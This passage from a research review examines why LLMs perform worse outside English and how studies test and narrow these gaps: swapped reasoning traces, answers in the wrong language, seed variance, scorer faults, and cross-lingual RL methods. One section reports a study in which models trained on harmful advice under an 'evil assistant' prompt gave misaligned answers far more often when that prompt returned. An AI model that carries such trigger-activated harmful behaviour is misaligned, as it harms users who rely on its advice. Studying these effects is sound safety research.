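| French | 159,675 | 24.6% | 812,283 | 31.3% |
| Arabic | 24,814 | 10.5% | 14,610 | 8.0% |
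| Hebrew | 20,002 | 4.0% | 2,753 | 10.8% |

In Arabic and Hebrew, neither model did much better than chance, and Qwen did worse than chance in Hebrew. Qwen clearly has the skill in English, so it isn't missing from the model as a whole. In French, Qwen mentioned the strategy about as often as in English but made the right move less than a third as often, so it seems to remember the strategy in French but fail to do the calculation.

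Ministral switched to a Latin script in the middle of its reasoning in only 3.7% of its Arabic game logs, but those logs contained 70% of its Arabic mentions of the strategy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the language of reasoning can retrieve knowledge that would otherwise be lost. But it is also possible that the model thinks of the "Nim-sum" first and then switches scripts to write the term. Requiring English reasoning in Nim, as in the board games, would help determine whether the switch causes the retrieval.

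Gemma made the winning first move at least 99.2% of the time in all eight languages. So even a small model can have this skill regardless of language, and something other than Arabic or Hebrew itself held Qwen and Ministral back. The findings may not apply to larger models, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test.

### Swapping the reasoning between languages

The German board games suggest that the reasoning trace can be the weak point even when the model has understood the prompt. A more direct test is to give the model a trace written for another language's version of the same question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using the MGSM arithmetic problems and several open models. The results here are for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

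They first made the model reason in each question's language by starting its trace with a short phrase in that language. Then they swapped the finished traces and asked for only the final answer.

| Question | Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | Telugu | 38% |
| Telugu | Chinese | 87% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 87% |
| Chinese | Telugu | 40% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on where the trace came from. The Telugu traces were also poor for reasons other than being in Telugu. When Zhao and colleagues translated them into English and paired them with the Telugu questions again, accuracy was 34%, slightly lower than before. (The paper reports that translation usually helped with both Swahili and Telugu traces, but its own results show this only for Swahili.)

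The 87% may reflect copying rather than an ability to solve Telugu problems given good reasoning to follow, because a finished trace normally contains the answer. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace. The model gave the altered number as its answer to 54% of the Chinese questions and 28% of the Telugu ones. A Telugu question with a Chinese trace is therefore a poor test of whether the model understood any Telugu.

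The language of the question did make some difference. With the same Swahili traces, the model scored 33% when the questions were in English and 26% when they were in Swahili.

The Swahili results also suggest that a capability is missing. In another part of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to reason in the language of the question but didn't force it to. Models often ignore that instruction for languages with little training text and reason in English. The model still scored 26% on the Swahili questions, the same as when it had to reason in Swahili. If it often reasoned in English, as seems likely, it was probably misreading the questions, which reasoning in a stronger language couldn't fix. Gemma had far less to misread in the board games, because the squares were numbered and the rules stayed the same.

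For multi-step reasoning, the answer therefore depends on whether the model understands the question. If it does, reasoning in English can close much of the gap, as it did in the German games. Changing the reasoning language cannot supply that understanding when it is missing.

### The right answer in the wrong language

A model can also understand a question and find the answer, but give it in another language. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, measured how often this happens with general-knowledge questions. They fine-tuned four small models on a set of questions in English, and separate copies on the same questions in each of six other languages. They then tested the models on new questions, which needed facts that the fine-tuning data didn't contain.

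Their measure, short for "Correct Concept, Correct Language", uses only questions whose answer is written differently in English and the other language. If $C_{\text{same}}$ is the number of correct answers in the language of the question and $C_{\text{English}}$ is the number of correct answers in English, the ratio is

$$\text{CoCo-CoLa}=\frac{C_{\text{same}}}{C_{\text{same}}+C_{\text{English}}}$$

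These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Question language | Correct in either language: English-tuned | Correct in either language: tuned in the question's language | Ratio: English-tuned | Ratio: tuned in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65.2% | 63.2% | 19.2% | 90.1% |
| German | 64.6% | 60.2% | 15.2% | 92.6% |
| Hindi | 47.8% | 49.7% | 9.4% | 97.2% |

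The English-tuned copy answered French questions correctly about as often as the French-tuned one, but gave about four-fifths of those answers in English. A grader that accepted only French would have scored the English-tuned copy at about 13% and the French-tuned copy at about 57%, and most of that difference would have looked like missing knowledge. The preference for English was weaker before fine-tuning, when the model gave about half of its correct answers in French.

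The model had already given the right answer, so no special prompt was needed to show that the knowledge was present. Rahmati and colleagues also found that they could fix much of the problem by retraining only the later layers of the network, which seem to determine the output language. Retraining on a balanced set of only 200 questions per language raised the English-tuned Gemma model's average ratio from about 15% to 87%, but the share of answers that were correct in either language fell from about 62% to 56%.

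Most of the languages in this study are European and have plenty of training text. Hindi, the only one written in a different script, had lower accuracy whichever language the model was tuned in. This suggests that the model lacks knowledge or understanding in Hindi, in addition to its preference for English.

The evidence of an unused capability is therefore strong for output, at least in languages the model knows fairly well. The Greek-trained Qwen model had a similar problem with its reasoning traces, since it could reason in English but no longer did so when asked. Raj and colleagues trained a model that came to answer Indian-language questions in English. Counting its correct English answers separately would also help show how well it had understood the questions.

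## How can one show that a cue causes a gap?

To find out whether a training cue caused a gap, researchers have to change the cue and keep everything else the same. Comparing finished models from different developers can't settle this, because the models differ in many ways at once. A hint or a switch of reasoning language can reveal a skill that a model isn't using, but it can't show why the skill depends on the prompt. The gap could still come from a training cue, scarce Danish text or faulty grading.

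In practice, this takes several steps:

1. Prepare matched items.
2. Test every combination of language and format.
3. Run the same tests before and after training.
4. Repeat the training with the cue changed.
5. Repeat both kinds of training with several random seeds.
6. Score the same outputs with a second answer extractor.

### Testing every combination

Without matched items, a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions can look like a gap between languages. In an early comparison by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the English set contained easier questions. Their model scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English, which made it seem worse at reasoning in Greek. On identical questions, the difference shrank to 1.4 points.

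Changing two things at once is just as misleading. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a Korean model that reads a company policy and picks one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a software tool or refusing. The model scored 85.3% when it wrote its choice as a JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) and 70.7% when it chose a single token. Only the JSON version reasoned first, so the format's apparent advantage of almost 15 points could have come from the reasoning. Testing all four combinations of format and reasoning gave a different result for format.

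| | JSON object | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| With reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |

The two formats tied without reasoning, so the apparent format effect came from reasoning. The second row is harder to interpret because the two formats came with different instructions, which affected the reasoning.

Two faults can also mask each other's effects. When Peter and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Bengali MGSM problems, its score rose by 1.2 points with a better answer extractor alone, by 1.2 points with corrected questions alone, and by 8.4 points with both.

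An experiment can vary more than two parts of a prompt. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) separately switched the system prompt, the user's question and the descriptions of software tools between Arabic and English, which gave eight combinations.

### An invented example

Suppose the arithmetic model, after training on English problems with boxed answers, gets these scores on matched problems. The numbers are invented.

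| | Boxed answer | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80% |
| Danish | 82% | 60% |

Dropping the box costs 10 points in English and 22 in Danish. The interaction is the difference between these two losses:

$$I=(60-82)-(80-90)=-12$$

Danish free text scores 60%, which is 12 points below the 72% (90 − 8 − 10) expected if the losses from changing language and changing format were additive.

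Averages can hide an interaction. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) measured how many words models wrote in English and Norwegian. With English prompts, English responses averaged 427.8 words and Norwegian ones 203.8. With Norwegian prompts, the averages were 268.2 and 344.6. English responses were 74 words longer overall, but they were 224 words longer with English prompts and 76 words shorter with Norwegian prompts, an interaction of about 300 words.

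The interaction of −12 in the invented example has several possible explanations besides a training cue. One is chance. If $p$ stands for each of the four scores and $n$ is the number of problems, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 problems, the standard error is 8.0 points, so the interaction could plausibly be zero. With 400, it is 4.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −20 to −4. The formula treats the four sets of answers as independent. Matched problems usually give a more precise result, because a problem that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the others.

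The scale also matters, because the same change in log-odds moves a score of 90% by fewer percentage points than a score of 82%. In log-odds, the loss from dropping the box is 0.81 in English and 1.11 in Danish. If Danish had also lost 0.81, its free-text score would be 67%, and only about 7 of the 12 points would still need explaining.

The answer extractor could account for the rest. If 12 of every 100 Danish free-text answers are correct but misread by the extractor, the true score is 72% and the interaction disappears. The same outputs therefore need to be scored with a second extractor.

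### Comparing before and after

Even a real interaction doesn't prove that training caused the gap, because all four scores come from the trained model. The table adds two possible sets of scores from before training, and a control run described below.

| | English, boxed | English, free text | Danish, boxed | Danish, free text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, version A | 70% | 65% | 60% | 43% | −12 |
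| Before training, version B | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 0 |
| After training | 90% | 80% | 82% | 60% | −12 |
| After the control run | 89% | 87% | 83% | 80% | −1 |

In version A, the model had particular trouble with Danish free text before training, and training left the interaction unchanged. In version B, the interaction appeared during training, so only version B is evidence that training caused it.

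Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applied it to language models by comparing how performance changed on training text and on held-out text. The method assumes that performance on both sets would have followed similar trends without the training. In the Danish example, the corresponding assumption is that the interaction would have stayed at zero without the cue. This is doubtful because any training that raises some scores close to 100% can change the interaction.

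A control run replaces this assumption with a measurement. It uses the same starting model, English problems and number of steps, but half the prompts ask for a sentence instead of a box. If the interaction in this run is −1, always asking for a box accounts for −12 − (−1) = −11 points. The scores from before training cancel out in the subtraction because both runs start from the same model.

A control for language is harder to build than one for format. Replacing half the English problems with Danish ones would break the link between arithmetic and English, but it would also give the model more Danish, so either change could explain an improvement. A fairer design would give both runs the same amount of Danish text and include Danish arithmetic in only one. Even then, the Danish problems might help by teaching words such as *stykket*.

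Han and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they added practice on difficult decisions to their model's training. Their control added the same number of tokens of other company data, but calling a tool was the right action in 37.8% of the practice examples and only 11.1% of the control examples. The practised model found more cases that needed a tool, though part of that gain could come from calling tools more often in general.

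Changing the cue in several directions gives more convincing evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on data with cues about which sentence patterns certain verbs allow. The researchers strengthened, weakened or reversed the cues, or left them unchanged as a control, and used five seeds for each version. The measured preference shifted by an average of +0.73 with strengthened cues, −0.43 with weakened cues, −0.29 with reversed cues and +0.03 in the control. The shifts in the three altered versions were in the expected direction with every seed.

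### What changing only the seed can do

The random seed sets the starting values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Qwen model three times on the same Greek data, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
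| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

Average accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4. That was larger than the effect of any single change to the training data or method, so the researchers withdrew several conclusions. The reasoning trace was in Greek in all three runs, so they could still measure the effect on its language despite the noise in accuracy.

To detect a difference of $\Delta$ points nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the training needs about this many runs:

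$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With $\sigma=4.4$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per version and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not have the resources for. The 11-point difference in the invented example would take four runs per version if the interaction varied as much as the Greek scores. But three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, and its 95% interval in the Greek study is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

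One accuracy difference appeared across many runs. Six models that trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while nine that then trained on a mix that included ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. If the two recipes were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand. But that calculation doesn't account for the different versions of the training data the models used. Accounting for them leaves too few comparisons to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

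Other kinds of training can be much less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) ran reinforcement learning with three seeds on programming problems. The standard deviation was 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise in their own set-up instead of using a figure from another study.

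### Six faulty measurements

Running more seeds can't correct a measurement error that affects every run in the same way. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe six such errors in their own study and the check that exposed each one.

| Fault | Misleading result | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer used the last option mentioned anywhere in a response | The fine-tuned model led by 29.8 points | Reading the requested answer line first |
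| A commonsense test depended on how the model gave its answer | All 12 fine-tuned models lost ground, by 3.0 points | Asking for only a letter, which gave a gain of 1.7 points |
| 175 of 450 logic questions overlapped with the training data | Scores changed by 0.7 to 22.2 points without those questions | Searching for shared 13-word sequences |
| The same AI model had translated the mathematics test and written training examples | The fine-tuned model led the original by 0.6 points | Using 250 human translations, on which the original led by 1.1 points |
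| The scorer misread Greek numbers | Five correct answers counted as wrong | Rereading the code before using it as a reward |
| A default setting turned reasoning off | Only 1.1% of responses lacked the answer line, instead of 24% | Running the old model again and rescoring its earlier outputs |

A second extractor would probably have revealed the misread numbers and the wrongly chosen options. It would not have revealed the overlap with the training data, the biased translations or the disabled reasoning, because those faults affect the questions or the responses themselves.

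The checks can introduce errors too. Asking the model to answer with only a letter worked for the commonsense questions, but on the logic questions it reduced the original model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Those questions apparently required the model to write out its reasoning.

### A careful test that found no loss

A test that finds no gap needs the same care, because a small or noisy test may miss one. Han and colleagues checked whether their policy model, whose company-related training was all in Korean, made worse decisions when the policy was in English.

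Each of the 300 scenarios was defined by a list of facts, such as whether a customer still had to give consent. A program worked out the correct action from those facts. Language models then wrote each scenario in Korean and, separately, in English. Writing the English from the facts kept Korean phrasing out of it and left the correct action unchanged.

Han and colleagues tested every combination of document language and instruction language. They also had the models write the Korean text a second time, to measure how much new wording alone could change the score. The results are averaged over three training seeds and cover the 286 scenarios that passed quality checks in every version.

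| Document | Instructions | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Korean | 89.16% | 77.51% |
| Korean, rewritten | Korean | 88.69% | 76.22% |
| Korean | English | 89.63% | 76.81% |
| English | Korean | 88.34% | 76.34% |
| English | English | 88.34% | 77.86% |

With reasoning, the all-English version scored 0.82 points lower than the all-Korean one, with a 95% interval from −2.68 to +0.93. Rewriting the Korean text lowered the score by 0.47 points. Before creating any English text, Han and colleagues decided to count a difference as a language effect only if it was at least twice as large as the rewriting effect. The difference fell just short of that threshold, 0.94 points. They conclude that they detected no loss in English, but not that the two languages are equivalent. The interval still allows for a loss of more than two points.

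They also reported results that didn't fit. One of their planned checks failed because it required small differences to have the same sign for every seed, which is unlikely when the true difference is near zero. They called this a design error but didn't change the rule afterwards. An unplanned comparison showed a 1.51-point benefit from English instructions on English documents without reasoning. Its interval excluded zero, but they made no claim about it because they had looked at several such comparisons.

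Measuring the effect of rewriting also prevented a false conclusion about output format elsewhere in the study. On one version of the Korean text, the share of necessary tool calls the model made was 12.4 percentage points higher when it chose a single token instead of writing JSON, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance. When other models rewrote the same scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

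Similar scores in both languages don't prove that what the model learned in Korean carried over to English, because it may have been able to make these decisions in English before the Korean training. Han and colleagues therefore looked at what the added practice on difficult decisions changed. Without reasoning, the practice raised scores by about 3 points in both languages compared with the control data, but neither gain was reliable enough for them to claim transfer. The study also used only one model and invented policies, so it can't rule out losses on real company documents.

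### Searching for failures automatically

Researchers can search for questions that a model answers correctly only in English, instead of testing a fixed set. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, automated this search for 16 languages. They began with English multiple-choice questions and their translations. A language model then added distracting sentences that didn't change the correct answer but were related to a wrong one. For example, it added a sentence about London's cultural life to a question whose answer was Auckland.

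Five models answered each new version in both languages. If $E$ is the share of models that were right in English and $T$ the share that were right in the other language, the question's score is

$$V=E^2-T$$

A question that all five models get right in English and only one gets right in Korean scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The program saved questions that scored above 0.8 and added more distractions to the most promising of the others, a method called beam search. Each saved question usually cost less than five cents to find.

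The search produced more than 6,000 question pairs. Models answered almost all of them correctly in English, but most models lost over 50 points on average in the other languages. These figures don't estimate the average gap, because the program kept questions for showing a gap. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in English and Danish, getting 60 right only in English and another 60 right only in Danish. Its average gap is zero, but someone who collected only the first 60 would report 100% in English and 0% in Danish.

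Xu and colleagues found evidence that selection matters strongly. Plain translations of the original questions produced no qualifying pairs in Chinese, Japanese, French or German. Adding distractions without a search produced 2 to 7 pairs per 100 original questions, and the full search produced 13 to 59. The choice of models used in the search also mattered. GPT-4o's accuracy in Chinese fell by nearly 30 points on questions found with other models, and by much more when the search included it.

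Selection also favours bad translations, because models are likely to get a mistranslated question right only in English. Four students checked samples of the pairs and judged 98% of the Spanish questions equivalent to the English, but only 83% of the Amharic ones. They used translation tools, so they may have missed some errors.

The method is better suited to finding suspicious cases than to measuring a gap. A researcher could take the Danish questions it finds, write new versions with different names and numbers, and test whether the model still fails. Restoring the training template would then help show whether the failures depend on a cue.

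### Predicting which prompts bring a behaviour back

Researchers could test far fewer prompts if they could tell from a model's internal state which ones will trigger something it learned in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tested this on two versions of Qwen2.5. In one experiment, the models were trained on harmful advice, with a prompt that called them evil assistants. The other was a version of the capitals experiment by Tan and colleagues, with a training prompt that asked for capitals.

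The researchers then tried about 20 system prompts for each behaviour and measured how often the behaviour returned. With no system prompt, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average, but the original training prompt raised this to 48.1%.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the network. The researchers recorded it at the end of each prompt, before the model began to answer. They compared this state, $a$, with the average state from training, $b$, using cosine similarity:

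$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The table shows how well this measure ranked the prompts. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking. For comparison, the table also includes a measure based only on how similar the prompts' texts were.

| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
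| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Hidden states were clearly the better predictor in these experiments. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation but made no comparable adjustment to the text measure. Some of the prompts also asked for the behaviour directly. A model told to give bad advice may just be following the instruction, whatever it learned in training. Subtracting the original model's rate of the behaviour under each prompt would have helped to separate instruction-following from the effect of training.

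These results are correlations, and they concern style and conduct, not a skill such as arithmetic. The method would also be hard to apply to language gaps, because a Danish prompt puts a model in a different state from an English one even if the model handles both equally well.

A causal test would change the hidden state and measure the effect on behaviour. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) altered the parts of the hidden state that seemed to distinguish languages. The change that helped accuracy most raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MGSM from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of responses in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

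Punglia and colleagues then changed only the prompt. They kept each problem in its original language but wrote the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points across nine languages, and almost no responses stayed in the language of the problem. This gain was similar to the one from changing the hidden states, which suggests that the earlier change had helped mainly by switching the model to a stronger language.

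## What closes the gap, and at what cost?

Prompting a model to reason in a stronger language can raise its score without any training, but the response may then be in the wrong language. Changing the reward, the variety of prompts or the language of the tasks during training can also help. The gains are hard to rank because the studies use different models, tests and baselines, and a higher score in a weak language doesn't always mean a smaller gap.

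### Mixing languages within a task

English text about medicine and computer security is plentiful, but Korean problems with checkable answers are scarce. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, made such problems out of English text:

1. A language model picked an informative passage from an English document and chose a piece of it to hide. A program checked that the piece appeared word for word and replaced it with a blank.
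2. The model wrote eight wrong ways to fill the blank, which gave a question with nine options.
3. A second model translated the passage and the options into Korean.
4. The researchers then mixed the languages, which linguists call code-switching. Some questions had a passage in one language and options in the other. In others, the passage itself switched languages partway through its sentences.

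Code-switching might turn the chair problem into "En skole bestiller 48 chairs til 25 kroner apiece." The correct option is the same in every version, so one simple program can grade them all.

Park and colleagues trained small models on several versions of this data with a variant of GRPO. The versions drew on the same pool of security questions and differed only in the language of those questions. About 40% of the prompts in each version were general problems in mathematics, science and instruction-following. These are SmolLM3-3B's average scores on three security tests.

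| Security questions in training | Korean tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| None, only general problems | 50.2% | 64.9% |
| English | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| Korean | 58.5% | 67.8% |
| English and Korean, in separate questions | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Separate and mixed questions | 61.5% | 68.3% |

Across three random seeds, the average was 58.7% (standard deviation 0.4 points) for Korean questions alone and 61.5% (0.2 points) with mixed ones, so the 2.8-point advantage is unlikely to be noise. Switching languages within the passage helped more than switching between the passage and the options.

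The size of the remaining gap to English is less certain. On SecEval, one of the three tests, the mixed-language model scores 57.3% in Korean in the main results, but a breakdown of paired questions in the same paper implies 26.3%. The English figures agree, at about 63%, so the gap is either 5 points or 36. By either count, mixing adds about 6 points over separate questions.

The benefit was smaller in medicine. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 35.9% on Korean medical tests after training with mixed questions and 35.2% with Korean ones alone. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 28.3% with mixed questions and 27.8% with separate ones. These are single runs, so both differences could be due to chance.

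The Swahili security score rose from 40.4% to 42.8%, slightly more than with any other version of the data. But the same training raised the English score from 61.1% to 71.2%, so the gap between the two languages grew from 20.7 points to 28.4.

Each training run took about 2,500 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 13 days on eight of them. That doesn't include running the models that wrote and translated the questions.

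### Generating the same task in many languages

Translating templates takes less work than translating problems one at a time. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) provides translated templates in 14 languages for 94 kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and games. A program fills in a template, works out the answer and grades the response. The same random seed produces the same problem in every language, so the program can generate a practically unlimited supply of matched problems.

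Claude Sonnet 4 translated the templates, and native speakers checked sample problems in ten languages, though not in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili. The original program had some English grammar built in, such as forming plurals by adding an "s", so the researchers changed phrases such as "3 tigers" to "tiger: 3". They left out ten tasks that depend on English, such as turning one word into another by changing one letter at a time.

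Users can also adjust the difficulty, which matters for GRPO because a model may need easier problems in Swahili than in English before it gets any rewards to learn from. At the default difficulty, Qwen3-1.7B solved 28.4% of the problems in English and 9.9% in Swahili.

Dobler and colleagues tested existing models and didn't train any, so their paper doesn't show that the tasks close a gap. They acknowledge that templates capture little of the variety of real language. The best evidence for training on generated problems in many languages comes from *GRPO Beyond English*, where such training taught models to match the language of the prompt.

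### More text can make things worse

Training a model on a small amount of additional text in languages it has seen too little of can make it less accurate. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of two 7B models on 235.5 million tokens, mostly from TED talks translated into 12 languages, then tested them on factual questions without answer options. The score of OLMo 2, which had trained mostly on English, fell from 24.6% to 17.1%, and that of Qwen2.5, which had seen more languages, fell from 47.7% to 38.9%.

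OLMo 2 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, so it probably hadn't forgotten the facts. Von Rad and colleagues think the new text disrupted how the models write answers. The layout of that text may be the cause, since each passage appeared next to its translations in random order. A model could learn from this to repeat itself in another language instead of stopping, although the researchers didn't test that explanation. We can't infer much from this result about the effect of adding billions of tokens of ordinary Danish or Marathi text.

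### A judge with the English solution

A model can't learn from a reward for correct answers when all its attempts fail, which often happens in languages it handles poorly. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) address this in *Gained In Translation* with a method called SP3F. They translated English mathematics problems and solutions into 18 languages and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it generated eight answers to each problem.

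An answer earned one point for being correct, one for using a box and one for being at least 70% in the right language. It also earned up to one point from a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answers in pairs. The judge could see the English solution, and picked the answer closer to it. The judge's part of the reward for answer $i$ is its average result against the other seven:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\text{ beats }j)$$

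The judge compared each pair in both orders, because language models often favour whichever answer comes first. $P$ is 1 if answer $i$ won both times, 0.5 if it won once and 0 if it lost both times. An answer that won five comparisons outright, split one and lost one would score 5.5/7, or 0.79. These scores can differ even if all eight answers are wrong, so GRPO still has a training signal.

| Qwen2.5-7B | School maths (MGSM) | Competition maths | Reading (Belebele) | Exam questions (Global MMLU Lite) | In the right language |
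|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 78.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 33.7% | 26.7% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 82.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no judge | 65.3% | 44.5% | 68.2% | 53.2% | 96.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge | 72.5% | 56.8% | 67.5% | 50.8% | 95.4% |

The rise from the first row to the third is a poor measure of improvement in reasoning. The reading questions have four options, so a score of 7.5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing and must largely reflect answers that the grader couldn't read. The last two rows make a better comparison. The judge raised scores by 7 and 12 points in mathematics, the subject of the training, and lowered them by 1 to 2 points on the other tests.

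Most of that benefit may come from having a judge at all. In a separate comparison, models averaged 64.6% when the judge was given the English solution and 63.5% when it wasn't. The solution still made the judge more accurate. When both final answers were wrong, the judge picked the sounder reasoning 59.9% of the time with the solution and 46.5% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

Judging takes a lot of compute. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and each pair is compared twice, so each problem needs 56 comparisons. Training used 32 problems in each of 500 steps, which comes to about 900,000 calls to the judge.

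### Rewarding agreement with an English expert

Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, also compared responses with English ones, but replaced the judge with numerical measures of similarity. A large expert model, Qwen3-235B, answered each question in English. The model in training then answered it in one of eight other languages and earned the reward

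$$R=(R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{direct}}+R_{\text{translated}})\times R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ measures how well the final answer matches the expert's, using COMET, a program that scores translations. The next two terms measure how similar the reasoning is in meaning, one by comparing the two languages directly and the other by translating the response into English first. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

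| Average over four tests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on translated responses | 53.0% | 76.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a general reward model | 52.0% | 74.9% |
| Reward for agreement with the expert | 59.6% | 80.2% |

(The abstract gives gains of 16.41% and 10.17%, but these are relative to the starting scores. In points, they are 8.4 and 7.4.)

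The method also narrowed the Llama model's gap on MGSM from 11.7 points to 1.8. Its English score rose from 82.3% to 83.8%, while its average in the other languages used in training rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. Scores rose in six languages outside the training set as well.

This is the clearest reduction of a gap among these studies, but the comparison omits the most obvious alternative, ordinary RLVR on the same translated questions. The reinforcement learning baseline used a general-purpose reward model and didn't check answers against a known solution. RLVR might have done as well, at least where a program can check the answer. Similarity is also a loose test of correctness, since a fluent solution that ends in 1,100 could score nearly as high as one that ends in 1,200.

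Training requires the expert, a translation model and two scoring models in addition to the model being trained. Faisal and colleagues say the expert's ability limits what the method can achieve. They leave to future work the possible biases from using English as the standard.

### Getting the same facts in every language

Facts are a harder test because a model may store them separately in each language. Von Rad and colleagues built 58,807 multiple-choice questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each in the same 12 languages. An earlier version of their paper, titled *Improving Cross-Lingual Factual Recall via Consistency-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used about 100,000 facts.

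Their version of GRPO treats a question in all 12 languages as one attempt. The model makes eight such attempts, each with the reward

$$R=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell+b$$

For each language, $r_\ell$ is 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that isn't among the options. The bonus $b$ is 1 if all 12 answers are right. Eleven right answers and one wrong option earn 11 points, while 12 right answers earn 13, so the twelfth right answer is worth twice as much as any other.

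Von Rad and colleagues intend this to focus training on facts the model knows in some languages but not others. But the formula does this only if results vary between attempts. Suppose the model always answers correctly in 11 languages and always picks a wrong option in Swahili. Every attempt earns 11 points, so all the GRPO scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the most consistent kind of gap.

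The method was compared with supervised fine-tuning and two other ways of making answers agree across languages, DCO and CM-Align. DCO, introduced in *Optimizing Language Models for Crosslingual Knowledge Consistency*, brings the probabilities of the possible answers closer together across languages. CM-Align uses the model's own English behaviour as the standard. The multiple-choice scores are averages over the nine languages with the most text.

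| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | No options, trained languages | No options, new languages | Right in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.1% | 50.5% | 39.9% | 8.7% |
| DCO | 59.4% | 47.1% | 35.9% | 11.8% |
| CM-Align | 57.1% | 53.3% | 39.0% | 6.9% |
| GRPO across languages | 59.4% | 57.1% | 44.0% | 7.7% |

The best method depends on the aim. DCO produced the most consistent multiple-choice answers but didn't help when the model had to write the answer itself. GRPO helped most with written answers, though CM-Align did better on OLMo 2, probably because English is a more useful standard for a model that knows it much better than other languages. Even the best result leaves nearly nine in ten facts wrong in at least one language.

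GRPO widened the gap between English and Chinese in OLMo 2 by about 5 points, although the researchers report that it narrowed the spread between the model's strongest and weakest languages. They base this on relative gains of 55% for Chinese and only 17% for English. In absolute terms, Chinese rose 5.4 points, from 9.8% to 15.2%, while English rose about 11 points from 62.9%. The gap between English and Arabic did shrink, by about 2 points, as Arabic rose from 7.9% to 20.7%.

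Answers that agree across languages can still be wrong. Von Rad and colleagues warn that the training could make a model repeat the same false or biased claim in more languages.

### Training that tolerates new prompt formats

To address dependence on the template, Tang and colleagues developed Prompt-Invariant RLVR, or PIRL. It has three parts:

- The training prompts use five templates instead of one.
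- The reward has three levels. A correct answer in the requested place earns 1, a wrong answer there earns 0, and a response without an answer there earns −1. A small bonus of up to 0.01 depends on how well the meaning of the response fits the correct answer.
- A search procedure alters the numbers that represent the instruction inside the model, within a set limit, to find a variation on which the model does badly. A consistency penalty then discourages the model from responding differently to it.

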